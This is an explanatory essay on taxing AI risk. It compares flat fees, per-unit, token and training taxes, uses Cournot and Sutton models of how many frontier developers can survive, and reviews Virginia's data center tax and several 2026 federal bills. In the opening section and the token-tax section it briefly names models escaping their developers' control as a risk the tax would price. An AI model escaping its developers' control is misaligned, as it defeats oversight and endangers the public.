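# Taxes on AI risk as barriers to entry, and whether market concentration makes AI development safer

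## What is a corrective tax on AI risk, and how could it change who competes?

A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, makes people pay for the harm their activity does to others. It is named after the English economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that markets go wrong when prices leave out part of what an activity costs society. The part left out is an externality, a cost (or sometimes a benefit) that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. One of Pigou's examples was factory smoke. A factory pays for its coal and workers but not for the damage its soot does to the neighbors. A tax equal to that damage gives the owner a reason to burn less coal or fit a filter.

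Some researchers want to apply the same idea to AI. Advanced models can make cyberattacks cheaper, help people build weapons, or escape their developers' control, and most of the damage would fall on people outside the company that built the model. A tax could make developers pay for that risk. It would also raise developers' costs, which might protect companies already in the market (incumbents) from companies trying to join it (entrants). Even if it did, a market with fewer developers could be either safer or more dangerous.

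Suppose a company can earn $100 million by releasing a model that also makes it easier to break into hospital computers, and hospitals can expect to lose $130 million as a result. The company bears none of that loss, so it releases the model. If a tax charged the company for the expected damage, releasing the model as it stands would lose $30 million. But if $20 million of safeguards would cut the expected damage to $10 million, the company could pay for the safeguards and the tax and still keep $70 million. The tax has to fall when the expected damage falls, because a tax that stayed the same with or without safeguards would raise money without giving the company any more reason to add them.

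In their survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count catastrophic risk among AI's externalities because developers keep the gains from frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of the day), while everyone else, including future generations, shares the small chance of disaster. They acknowledge that a corrective tax is hard to set, since it should equal the expected harm from a small increase in the activity, and for catastrophes both the probability and the damage are speculative.

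Even regulators with a good estimate face a second difficulty. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer who expects less harm than the rest of society does, and a regulator who cannot observe how much less. If the regulator charges for damage after it happens, the developer expects to pay little and takes too little care. Charging in advance can correct the release decision, but it may lead to too much experimentation beforehand. The economists prefer an approval process in which the regulator either permits release or first requires a limited trial and uses the results to decide on full deployment. Their model has only one developer, so it cannot show how a tax affects competition.

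### The stages at which a tax could fall

Every tax needs a base, meaning the thing that the tax office counts. AI offers several, strung along the path from hardware to profit.

A government could tax AI at several points, from the chips to the profits. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, includes both a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. At the data center, a government could tax electricity, water or purchases of computing time. An electricity tax would cover both the training and everyday use of models, but also ordinary web hosting in the same building. A tax on training compute would be narrower, counting only the chip time used to make a model. A tax on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, would rise with use, but Faivre and Cen point out that it would miss much of the work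 of developing models. A government could also tax revenue or profits. A profit tax would spare any company that loses money. According to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI currently pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

Faivre and Cen favor taxing AI close to the user when harm grows with use, and further upstream when production itself is dangerous and can't be undone. For catastrophic risk, that would seem to mean taxing training. But they expect developers to get around any cutoff based on model size or training compute by rearranging their work to stay just below it. For large-model risks they suggest taxing unusually high profits instead, though they concede that such a tax doesn't put a price on any particular harm.

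### Fixed, variable and sunk costs

The stage also decides which of a developer's costs goes up, and for entry this matters as much as the size of the tax.

A fixed cost does not change with how much a company sells. Training a model, for example, costs the same whether the model later serves a thousand customers or a hundred million. Variable costs, such as the electricity and chip time needed to answer each query, rise with sales. A sunk cost cannot be recovered. A developer that gives up can resell its chips, but not the months of computing it spent on a failed model. A tax on training therefore adds to a cost that is both fixed and sunk, while a token tax adds to variable cost. This is why a flat fee and a per-unit tax can affect newcomers quite differently.

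Sunk costs matter because high fixed costs alone do not protect incumbents. Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, recalls the standard argument that if newcomers could recover all their costs on exit, they would enter whenever prices rose, take a share of the profit and leave. Incumbents would then have to keep prices low even with no rivals in the market.

### Two definitions of a barrier to entry

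Economists disagree about what counts as a barrier to entry, and two definitions dominate the antitrust literature. Joe Bain defined a barrier as anything that lets established companies keep prices above their lowest achievable average cost without attracting new competitors. George Stigler defined it as a cost that an entrant must bear but established companies do not.

A small model by Schmalensee shows how a tax that everyone pays equally separates the two. One company is already in the market, and others may join by paying a sunk entry cost. Each company decides how much to sell, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. In dollar terms, buyers take (1 − P) billion units at a price of P dollars, and extra units cost nothing to produce. If N entrants join the first company, each company earns 1/(N + 2)² billion dollars before the entry cost, which is $111 million with one entrant,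 $62.5 million with two and $40 million with three. Companies stop entering when the next one would earn less than the entry cost.

Schmalensee's model has no tax, but we can add one with simple arithmetic. Suppose entry costs $50 million, the first company has already spent that much, and the government then charges every company the same tax.

| Tax per company | Entry cost with tax | Companies in the market | Price | First company's profit |
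|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | 3 | $0.25 | $12.5 million |
| $10 million | $60 million | 3 | $0.25 | $2.5 million |
| $20 million | $70 million | 2 | $0.33 | $41.1 million |
| $70 million | $120 million | 1 | $0.50 | $130 million |

Stigler would find no barrier in any row, because the entrant and the incumbent pay the same, while Bain would find one in every row, and a higher one once the tax reaches $20 million and keeps out a company that would otherwise have entered. Schmalensee sides with Bain for antitrust purposes, because the number of entrants in the model depends on what an entrant has to pay, not on the gap between its costs and the incumbent's. The same reasoning applies to an AI tax, which can keep companies out even if it treats everyone equally, so Bain's definition is more useful here.

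In the table, a $10 million tax doesn't change who competes, because there is enough profit to absorb it. A $20 million tax drives out a rival, which leaves the first company better off than before, even after it pays the tax. An incumbent could therefore have a selfish reason to support a tax on itself.

In this very simple model, companies sell identical products and cannot choose to outspend one another, although frontier developers plainly do. The model also doesn't imply that more companies are always better. Each entrant pays the entry cost again, and Schmalensee shows that this duplicated spending can outweigh what buyers gain from lower prices.

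### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of every company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Two equal companies score 5,000 and three score about 3,333, so the taxes in the table above would raise the index from about 3,333 to 5,000 and then to 10,000.

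Squaring gives large companies more weight. Four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest one leaves and the others pick up its customers in proportion to their size, the index rises to about 3,580, which is higher than for three equal companies. Because the index is based on sales, it misses some safety risks, such as a dangerous model that a company trains and keeps in-house. The number of companies able to train at the frontier is therefore worth tracking separately.

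### AI taxes in late 2026

Ramzanali sorts 34 AI tax options by target: data centers, chips, data, AI companies and their products, automation, and the general tax code. Their aims include replacing lost payroll taxes, discouraging layoffs, and checking concentrated economic power. Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, also surveys the options. Tracy Gordon and Patel had already objected in August, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, that lawmakers were choosing among taxes before deciding what they wanted a tax to accomplish.

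Virginia has gone furthest, by taxing the electricity that data centers use. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) describes the tax as the first of its kind. Operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028, whether or not the computers are running AI (Virginia General Assembly, 2026, *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax*). The tax raised $91.4 million in the first four months of the fiscal year, and the state expects $600 million by the end of June (Schmidt, 2026, *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*).

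Virginia's tax looks like a corrective tax on electricity use, but its details mostly suggest that it is meant to raise revenue. The first $600 million each year goes to the state's general fund, and operators get the excess back in proportion to what they paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, revenue reaches that cap at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Consumption beyond that changes how operators share the bill but not the total. Virginia also kept its sales tax exemption for data center equipment, so it subsidizes the machines while taxing their power. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, also raises the worry that a state that relies on this money may come to want more data centers.

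Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, and place the shares in a public fund. Roll Call, in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), judged the bill unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, as his office stressed in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. That power would have to come from owning the shares, because the tax itself would take the same fraction of stock from a careful developer as from a reckless one.

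Three more federal proposals followed in August, which Leddy describes in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Their stated purposes differ.

| Measure | Status | What it taxes | Corrective, or revenue only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's electricity tax | In force since July 2026 | Data center electricity, 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | Mostly revenue, with a mild incentive to save power |
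| Representative Salinas's bill | Introduced August 2026 | Electricity at data centers above one megawatt, 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Partly corrective, for power use; revenue could go to land, housing and cleanup |
| Senator Wyden's draft | Published August 2026 | Gross receipts of data center operators | Revenue, with priority for people whom AI harms economically |
| Representative Casar's bill | Introduced August 2026 | Tokens, at a rate linked to unemployment | Partly corrective, for job losses; also funds jobs programs |
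| Senator Sanders's bill | Unveiled June 2026 | Half the stock of large AI companies, once | Revenue and public ownership |

None of the five is a corrective tax on AI risk in the sense of the hospital example, because a developer that doubled its spending on safeguards would owe the same amount.

No government appears to tax the training of frontier models as such. None of the options Ramzanali lists is a tax on training runs. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), published in June by ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues against a proposed tax. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes governments still struggling to define what they would count. The effect of a training tax on competition therefore has to be inferred from theory, the economics of the industry, and other taxes and industries.

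### From a tax to safety in two steps

A tax on AI risk could change safety by changing who competes. For this to happen, the tax must reduce the number of frontier developers, and that number must affect how safely they develop AI.

The first link fails if the tax is too small to change anyone's decision, like the $10 million tax above, or if training costs already keep almost everyone out. The effect on competition also depends on how the tax is designed. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax can burden small companies less than other AI rules do, because every company already files taxes and few can afford a compliance team. They also warn that lobbying could reshape a tax to protect incumbents.

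The second link is uncertain, because having fewer rivals could make AI development safer, less safe, or neither. With fewer rivals, developers may feel less pressure to cut corners and find it easier to agree on limits. But they may also face fewer outsiders with the skill and motive to expose their mistakes. Separately from any effect on competition, a corrective tax directly makes carelessness more expensive, however many companies there are. A tax that doesn't depend on a developer's safeguards has no such direct effect, but it could still drive out competitors.

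## Does it matter whether the tax is a flat fee or rises with use?

A government could raise similar revenue by charging every AI developer a fixed sum or by charging for each unit of AI they sell. A flat fee tends to leave fewer, larger developers. A per-unit tax leaves more developers in the market but reduces total use more than a flat fee does. The better choice for safety depends on whether the danger comes mainly from developing models or from using them.

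### How many companies can survive

Schmalensee's market of identical companies is a special case of the Cournot model. The general model also allows for a cost of producing each unit, which a per-unit tax can raise.

Suppose the price is P = a − Q when the companies together sell Q units. Each unit costs c to produce, and each company also pays a fixed cost F. For an AI developer, F is roughly the cost of training, and c is the cost of one more unit of use.

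A company that sells one more unit earns the margin P − c on it, but the extra sale also lowers the price of everything else the company sells. If the company already sells q units, it loses about q this way, so it expands until its margin equals q. With n companies doing the same, the margin is a − nq − c. Setting that equal to q gives

q = (a − c)/(n + 1).

Profit before the fixed cost is margin times quantity, or q × q, so each company earns

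((a − c)/(n + 1))².

This shrinks as companies join, and they keep joining until the next one could not cover F. The textbook chapter *Cournot Industry Performance* writes this as two conditions: n companies can each pay F, but n + 1 could not. The number that survive is therefore the largest whole number no greater than

(a − c)/√F − 1.

A flat fee T raises the fixed cost from F to F + T, while a per-unit tax t raises the unit cost from c to c + t.

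### The same revenue, two different markets

Let a − c be 12 and F be 4, in arbitrary units. With no tax, 12/2 − 1 = 5 companies survive. Each sells 2 units and earns 4, just enough to pay its fixed cost. A sixth company would push each company's earnings down to about 2.9, so it stays out.

A flat fee of 5 raises the fixed cost to 9, so 12/3 − 1 = 3 companies survive. A per-unit tax of 2 instead reduces the 12 to 10, so 10/2 − 1 = 4 survive.

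| | No tax | Flat fee of 5 | Per-unit tax of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Output per company | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Total output | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Price minus production cost | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Herfindahl index | 2,000 | 3,333 | 2,500 |

For similar revenue, the flat fee removes two companies and one unit of output, while the per-unit tax removes one company and two units of output.

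A company can't reduce a flat fee by selling less. To afford the fee, it has to earn more, which becomes possible once some rivals leave and the remaining companies pick up most of the customers those rivals had. Under the per-unit tax, each surviving company sells as much as before, but the price rises by the full 2. Buyers therefore want less and bear the whole tax, even though the companies send it to the government.

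With these numbers, companies exactly break even, so even a tiny tax would eventually drive one out. In real markets, companies usually earn somewhat more than that, because the number of companies has to be whole. According to *Cournot Industry Performance*, two companies can together keep up to 39 percent of a monopolist's profit, after fixed costs, without attracting a third. For five companies, the limit is about 15 percent. A tax that companies can cover from this profit drives none of them out, as with the $10 million tax in Schmalensee's market.

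The table also shows where the market eventually settles, which may take a while. Suppose the five companies have already paid for training and can't recover the money. Under the per-unit tax, each would still earn about 2.8 from selling, so all five would stay. Under the flat fee, each would earn 4 and owe 5, so one would leave. The remaining four would then earn 5.76 each, enough to pay the fee. Under either tax, one more company would leave only when developers had to pay for training again, as they do with each new generation of models.

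A market can even become more efficient when it has fewer companies because, as Schmalensee noted, each one duplicates the fixed cost. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, add that a newcomer takes some of its sales from existing companies. The newcomer counts all its sales as a gain, but for society some of them only move from one company to another. In this same linear model, they find that if three companies would be best for society, seven enter. They conclude that an entry tax, such as a licensing fee, would help. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, find that too many companies also enter in a wider class of markets.

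The worked example fits this pattern. Buyers' gains, company profits and tax revenue add up to 50 with no tax, 55.5 with the flat fee and 48 with the per-unit tax. Even without counting the harm from AI, the flat fee does best, because it saves two fixed costs of 4 each and reduces output only a little. The per-unit tax is better than no tax only if it prevents more than 2 units of harm.

### Matching the tax to the source of harm

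Suppose each developer has a 1 percent chance per year of a serious accident during training or of having a dangerous model stolen, whether or not it sells anything. If these chances are independent, five developers face a 4.9 percent chance per year of at least one such disaster. That falls to 3.9 percent with four developers and 3.0 percent with three. Driving developers out of the market is then part of how a tax reduces the risk, and the flat fee does more good than the per-unit tax. This assumes that the three remaining developers are no more dangerous than before, although each now sells 50 percent more.

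Other harms grow with use. If a fixed share of queries helps someone run a scam or break into a computer, that harm is proportional to total output. The flat fee cuts output from 10 to 9, which reduces the harm by only 10 percent, while the per-unit tax reduces it by 20 percent.

A single activity can cause both kinds of harm. Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, give the example of a steel furnace that releases pollution when it starts up, however much steel it then makes. Training a model is similar, because some of the danger exists before anyone uses it. Carlton and Loury show that a tax on each ton of steel generally can't fix this problem in the long run. The government wants to influence both the number of companies and the size of each, but the tax only changes the number, because it makes every ton more expensive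 by the same amount and so leaves the cheapest size for a steel mill unchanged.

Carlton and Loury's remedy combines the per-unit tax with a flat charge for each company. In the worked example, a government that wants three companies and a total output of 8 needs both a flat charge of about 3.1 and a per-unit tax of about 1.3. The flat charge can also become a rebate. If harm per unit rises as a company grows, many small companies are safer than a few large ones, so the government should make entry cheaper by exempting part of each company's output from the tax. If a company's harm grows with the square of its output, the right exemption is half its output. The per-unit tax works by itself only when harm depends on total output, regardless of how companies divide it.

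Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, replies that governments should tax smoke rather than steel. A tax on smoke would include the start-up pollution in each company's bill, so governments would not need to charge small companies a separate entry fee. It would also reward a steelmaker for fitting a filter, which a tax on steel does not. For AI, this supports charging for expected damage, as in the hospital example, instead of charging for tokens. But nobody can measure AI risk directly, and as long as governments have to tax something easier to count, Carlton and Loury's case for two charges still applies.

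Even a tax based on a perfect measure of risk could keep out a company worth having, because Spulber's result relies on each company being too small to change how much damage one more unit of pollution does. Frontier developers are large enough to change it. Suppose total damage is the square of total risk, and each developer creates one unit of risk. One developer causes 1 unit of damage and two cause 4, so the second adds 3. But with two developers, damage is rising at a rate of 4 per unit of risk, so a tax at that rate charges the second developer 4, which is more than the damage it adds. This overcharge would not happen with the independent accidents above, where each extra developer adds slightly less risk than the one before.

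### Why a token tax can miss training

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, define a token tax as a surcharge on model use, which the government collects at the point of sale. At a rate of 10 percent, a developer that bills a customer $1 for tokens owes 10 cents. The developer owes nothing on a model during training, because it has not yet sold any of that model's tokens. It pays the tax if it later releases the model and sells tokens, but it never pays if it keeps the model for its own research or programming, even though the model could still escape its control or be stolen.

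Irwin and colleagues designed their token tax to replace revenue that governments may lose when AI displaces workers, without discouraging investment in AI. They would even exempt sales between businesses. They rate the danger to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a tax on FLOPs, the arithmetic operations that chips perform. But a token tax doesn't cover training, which would be a serious gap in a tax on catastrophic risk.

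Representative Casar's bill has a similar gap. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that companies would at first pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The revenue measure includes some dealings with affiliated companies, so it may catch some use within a corporate group, but neither measure counts the computing that goes into training. In an op-ed in The American Prospect, Casar had called for counting the computing power behind both training and use, to stop companies from gaming the number of tokens.

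A tax on sales can still make it harder to pay for training. With a 3 percent revenue tax, a developer keeps 97 cents of each dollar, so it needs about 3.1 percent more revenue to cover the same training and other costs. In the Cournot model, this has the same effect on entry and output as raising both c and F by 3.1 percent, so a percentage tax works partly like a per-unit tax and partly like a flat fee. It can discourage a newcomer that needs revenue from customers to fund its training, but a developer that trains a model only for its own use doesn't pay it.

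The programmer Brian Slesinsky proposed a small fixed tax on each API call, a request that software sends to a model, to discourage people from running models in unsupervised loops. A reply, *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, objects that such a tax falls on use, where the risk is relatively low, and ignores training, where it is highest. Because the tax is a fixed sum, it could also favor larger models. If a call costs 1 cent on a small model and 10 cents on a large one, a 1-cent tax raises the prices to 2 cents and 11 cents, so the large model now costs only five and a half times as much instead of ten. A percentage tax would leave the ratio unchanged. The reply dates from the time of GPT-4, when people supervised most uses closely. Its view that use is fairly safe is harder to defend for AI agents that work alone for hours.

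Faivre and Cen warn that taxing only API use could push companies to develop AI in-house. A tax on data centers' electricity or computing time would cover training as well as use. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* favors taxing training runs directly, at rates that climb faster than the size of the run. Unlike a flat fee, this would give developers a reason to train smaller models.

### What the Cournot model leaves out

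The worked numbers show the direction of each effect but not how many AI developers a real tax would remove, because real developers differ in their costs, customers and funding. A fee that a large company can easily pay could close a small one, even if the small one is more careful. *Free Entry and Welfare with Different Firms*, by Galera, Rodríguez-Tejedo and Molero, shows by example that when companies differ, free entry can bring in too few of them. This weakens the argument that an entry fee makes the market more efficient.

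The economic model also assumes that all developers sell the same product. If they offer different kinds of AI models, a newcomer gives buyers more choice, and its profits don't capture all of that benefit. Mankiw and Whinston show that the uncaptured benefit can outweigh the waste from duplicated fixed costs, so that too few companies enter. A flat fee would then make the shortage worse.

The companies in the model don't race either. They decide how much to sell, but not how fast to develop or how carefully to test, so the three that remain after the flat fee can't become safer or more reckless than the original five. As in Schmalensee's version, they also can't outspend one another to build a better AI model. Real frontier companies can, so the cost of entry depends partly on how much rivals decide to spend.

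## Would frontier AI have only a few developers even without a tax?

Frontier AI would probably have only a few developers even without a tax. In some industries, companies compete by spending heavily on quality, and when the market grows, they spend more instead of leaving room for newcomers. If frontier AI is one of these industries, only a few developers can survive with or without a tax. Whether a tax lowers the number further depends on whether the tax increases with a company's spending on training.

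### Why some large markets stay concentrated

The economist John Sutton set out the theory in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), which distinguishes two kinds of sunk cost. Technology or law fixes an exogenous sunk cost, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo 2019) gives a license fee as another example. Companies choose how much to spend on an endogenous sunk cost, such as advertising or research, to outdo their rivals.

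When every sunk cost is exogenous, a larger market supports more companies. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give the formula from Sutton's book:

N = √(S/σ),

where N is the number of companies, S is what buyers spend in total and σ is the cost of entry. If entry costs $1 billion, a $25 billion market supports five companies and a $100 billion market supports ten. But if companies can attract buyers by spending on quality, a larger market also gives them more reason to spend. The cost of competing then rises along with the market, and there may never be room for a sixth company.

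Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries, and later studies mostly support it. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found that markets with only exogenous sunk costs can become less concentrated than other markets, and that their concentration falls faster as they grow. Symeonidis found that larger markets in British manufacturing were less concentrated, except where companies spent heavily on advertising or research.

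Early cinema shows how rising spending can drive out competitors. In the 1900s, European film companies at times supplied half the American market. American companies then raised their spending as their market grew. The European companies were profitable overall but could not keep up, and by 1920 their films had virtually disappeared from the United States. The historian Bakker traces the long dominance of eight surviving companies to this period.

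### How many companies can survive

In Sutton's model, companies first decide whether to enter, then how much quality to buy, and finally how much to sell. *Managing Spillovers* (Senyuta and Žigić, 2012) solves a version of the model starting from the last decision, because a company needs to know what quality will earn before deciding how much to buy.

Buyers look for the most quality per dollar, so a product that is 10 percent better can sell for a 10 percent higher price. Companies compete as in the Cournot model, except that buyers spend a fixed total, S. Before paying for quality, each company keeps a fraction of its revenue equal to its market share. A company with a third of a $100 billion market takes in $33.3 billion and keeps a third of that, or $11.1 billion. If there are N equal companies, each keeps S/N².

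**Quality.** Let u be a product's quality, and let the cost of reaching it be

F = A·u^γ.

The exponent γ measures how steeply cost rises with quality. If γ is 4, doubling quality multiplies the cost by 16, and raising quality by 1 percent raises the cost by about 4 percent. Changing the multiplier A changes the cost of every level of quality by the same proportion.

A company that improves its product takes customers from its rivals. With three companies in the $100 billion market, one that becomes 10 percent better than the other two raises its share from 33.3 to 37.5 percent and its earnings from $11.1 billion to $14.1 billion. For small improvements, each 1 percent of extra quality adds about 2(N − 1)²/N³ percent of S to earnings. Companies keep improving until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when

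γF = 2S(N − 1)²/N³.

**Entry.** Companies join until their earnings only just cover what they spend on quality:

F = S/N².

Putting this value of F into the previous equation gives 2(N − 1)²/N = γ, or

N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2.

N no longer depends on market size or A. When γ is 4, N is about 3.7, so the market supports three companies. Each spends $7.4 billion on quality and has $3.7 billion left. With a fourth company, each would earn only $6.25 billion before quality spending, less than the roughly $7 billion that competition would push it to spend on quality. If the market doubles, spending and earnings double too, so there is still no room for a fourth.

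Sutton's own equations also include a set-up cost and a basic level of quality that costs nothing extra. These matter in small markets, where companies don't yet find it worthwhile to pay for more quality. The result above applies to large markets. In Ford and Stern's numerical example, the market supports just over three companies when they begin to spend on quality, and the number falls toward 2.6 as the market grows. Buyers still gain, because quality rises faster than price.

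### What a training tax does to the number of developers

Sutton's theory doesn't cover taxes, but the effect of one can be worked out from his equations if developers buy quality through training. A 25 percent tax on training spending would multiply the cost of every level of quality by 1.25. This is equivalent to a higher A, which doesn't affect N, so the tax would leave the number of developers unchanged.

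Developers respond to the tax by training less. Each still spends the same total on quality, but part of it now goes to the government. An entrant has to pay the tax but no longer has to match such large training runs. Senyuta and Žigić's model includes a similar multiplier to represent the cost of guarding research from imitators, and it drops out of their entry condition too.

A flat fee does not cancel. With a fee of T, the entry condition becomes

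S/N² = F + T.

A fee equal to 5 percent of the market lowers N from about 3.7 to 2.8, or, rounded down, from three companies to two. The table compares this fee with a 100 percent tax on training, which raises similar revenue. Amounts are in billions of dollars, for a market of $100 billion and a γ of 4.

| | No tax | 100 percent tax on training | Flat fee of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 3 | 3 | 2 |
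| Training spending per company | 7.4 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Total training spending | 22.2 | 11.1 | 12.5 |
| Tax per company | 0 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Profit per company after all costs | 3.7 | 3.7 | 13.8 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 11.1 | 10.0 |

Either tax cuts total training spending by roughly half. The training tax leaves three developers, with models about 16 percent worse than before. The flat fee leaves two developers, each with a model about 4 percent worse and almost four times the profit. The training tax reduces the danger more if it comes mainly from how capable the best models are, while the flat fee reduces it more if it depends mainly on how many developers there are.

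The flat fee also matters less as the market grows. If buyers come to spend $200 billion and the fee stays at $5 billion, three developers can each pay it out of the $7.4 billion they have left after training. The government would have to keep raising the fee to exclude the third developer.

A training tax could even make room for another developer if its rate rose with the size of the training run, as *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* suggests. That would make costs rise more steeply with quality. If the tax raised the effective γ from 4 to 5, N would rise to about 4.3, enough for a fourth company.

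All this depends on the tax raising every developer's costs by the same proportion, which it might not do if some developers own their data centers and others rent. A tax on computing alone would also push developers to spend more on researchers and data, but this would not change the number of developers if all of them could switch equally well.

### Is frontier AI a natural oligopoly?

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue that strong forces push the AI market toward concentration. There are economies of scale, because training is a fixed cost and a developer's average cost therefore falls as its sales grow. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can check computer code, plan a holiday and give health advice. Established companies also have an advantage in hiring, because researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power. A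 newcomer often has to pay a premium to hire them away.

Korinek and Vipra worry that AI could follow the path of digital platforms. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to become dominant, until only one or a few remained. They add that a leading AI developer has an advantage that platforms did not, because it can use its better models to build the next generation faster.

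They point out that rising training costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, while market growth increases it. They leave open which will rise faster. Sutton's theory suggests that the two will rise together, because market growth gives companies a reason to spend more on training. The number of developers would then stay about the same. But his model assumes that every company pays the same price for quality. If the leader's own AI made its research much cheaper than anyone else's, the market could shrink to a single developer.

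Some legal scholars expect frontier AI to have only a few developers even without a tax. Tejas Narechania has argued that AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) find concentration at several stages of the AI supply chain and want the government to respond to it. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a Minnesota Law Review essay, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that three features of AI count against its being a natural monopoly.

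According to Goldstein and Salib, doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more training compute, so a company can get close to the frontier for a small fraction of the leader's budget. Improved training methods also halve the cost of reaching a given capability about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. A leader therefore has little time to charge high prices before cheaper rivals catch up.

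**Less need for user data.** Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Goldstein and Salib argue that this depends on well-designed problems and virtual environments, which engineers can build without a large base of users. If models improved mainly with data from users, AI could have a network effect like that of a social network, where each new user makes the service more valuable to the others.

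Goldstein and Salib draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who showed that innovation needs enough competition to push companies to improve and enough profit to pay for research. About four companies dominate frontier AI and others follow closely, which Goldstein and Salib think may be near the best balance of competition and profit. Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, they think the government should do nothing about it for now.

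These are good arguments against a permanent monopoly, but weaker ones against a market with only a handful of frontier developers.

The claim about slow returns to compute is a claim that γ is high. If doubling quality takes a thousand times as much compute, γ is about 10, and Sutton's equation gives six companies instead of three. A flat fee of 5 percent of the market would then cut the number to three. Even six may be an overestimate, because the number depends on how much buyers value the improvement. A coding agent that makes half as many mistakes might save its users far more than half their trouble, in which case adding a given amount of value takes less compute than the scaling figures suggest.

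Cheaper training doesn't help newcomers at the frontier either. It lowers A for everyone, so developers use the savings to train better models. A company can cheaply match last year's best models, but by then the leading developers have better ones.

Korinek and Vipra agree that user data is not the main source of better models, and Sutton's theory doesn't depend on it. Building environments for reinforcement learning is another way to spend money on quality, and most of that cost is sunk. The argument about innovation concerns whether concentration is harmful, not whether it will happen. Goldstein and Salib also set aside the possibility that slower progress would be safer, which they are sympathetic to but consider unrelated to market power.

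Their estimate of training costs gives a rough idea of how many companies the market could support. They compare a speculative cost of $1 billion for training GPT-5 with more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025, and conclude that fixed costs do not shut rivals out. If $13 billion were the whole market and training always cost $1 billion, the formula for exogenous sunk costs would give √13, or about 3.6, which rules out a monopoly but leaves room for only three companies. The market is larger than OpenAI's revenue, so it could support more, but the cost of a final training run leaves out failed experiments and much of the research.

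Price wars can also reduce the number of developers, because they leave less money to pay for training. Goldstein and Salib cite falling prices as evidence of healthy competition, and Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. But Polo explains that tougher price competition leads to fewer companies in the long run, and Symeonidis found this pattern in British manufacturing, including in research-intensive industries. In the extreme case, two companies with identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of running the models. Neither then earns anything toward its training costs, so only one can survive.

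### When copying and variety make more room

In Sutton's model, companies have to pay for all their quality themselves. An AI developer can get some of its quality from rivals by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Senyuta and Žigić study such copying in general. In their model, each company's quality is what it has bought itself plus a fraction of what every other company has bought.

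The fraction of one another's quality that companies absorb through copying has a large effect on how many survive. When γ is 4 and set-up costs are negligible, the model's entry condition gives three companies with no copying, four if they absorb a tenth, and seven if they absorb a fifth. Above a third, there is no upper limit, and the number keeps growing with the market. In general, the limit disappears once the fraction exceeds 2/(2 + γ). Copying makes it cheaper to keep up and gives each company less reason to spend, since its rivals share the benefit.

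The limit on the number of companies can return if companies protect their work. When Senyuta and Žigić let companies in their model pay to prevent copying, the companies did so if copying was heavy, and the market became concentrated again. AI developers might protect their work by blocking accounts that collect outputs in bulk, or by keeping their best models in-house. Senyuta and Žigić also assume that every company copies from every other, whereas distillation mostly helps followers. Distillation may therefore add companies just behind the frontier without adding any at the frontier itself.

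Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let a company start with a capable model without paying to train one. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta was willing to give its Llama models away because it earned its money from advertising and its first model was too weak to compete with the leaders as a paid product. A company like this doesn't need to recover its training costs from AI sales, so the usual limit on entry doesn't apply. Free models also take away buyers who don't need the best model, which in effect shrinks the market for frontier developers. In Sutton's model, a smaller market reduces developers' training budgets more than it reduces the number of developers, but it makes a flat fee harder to pay.

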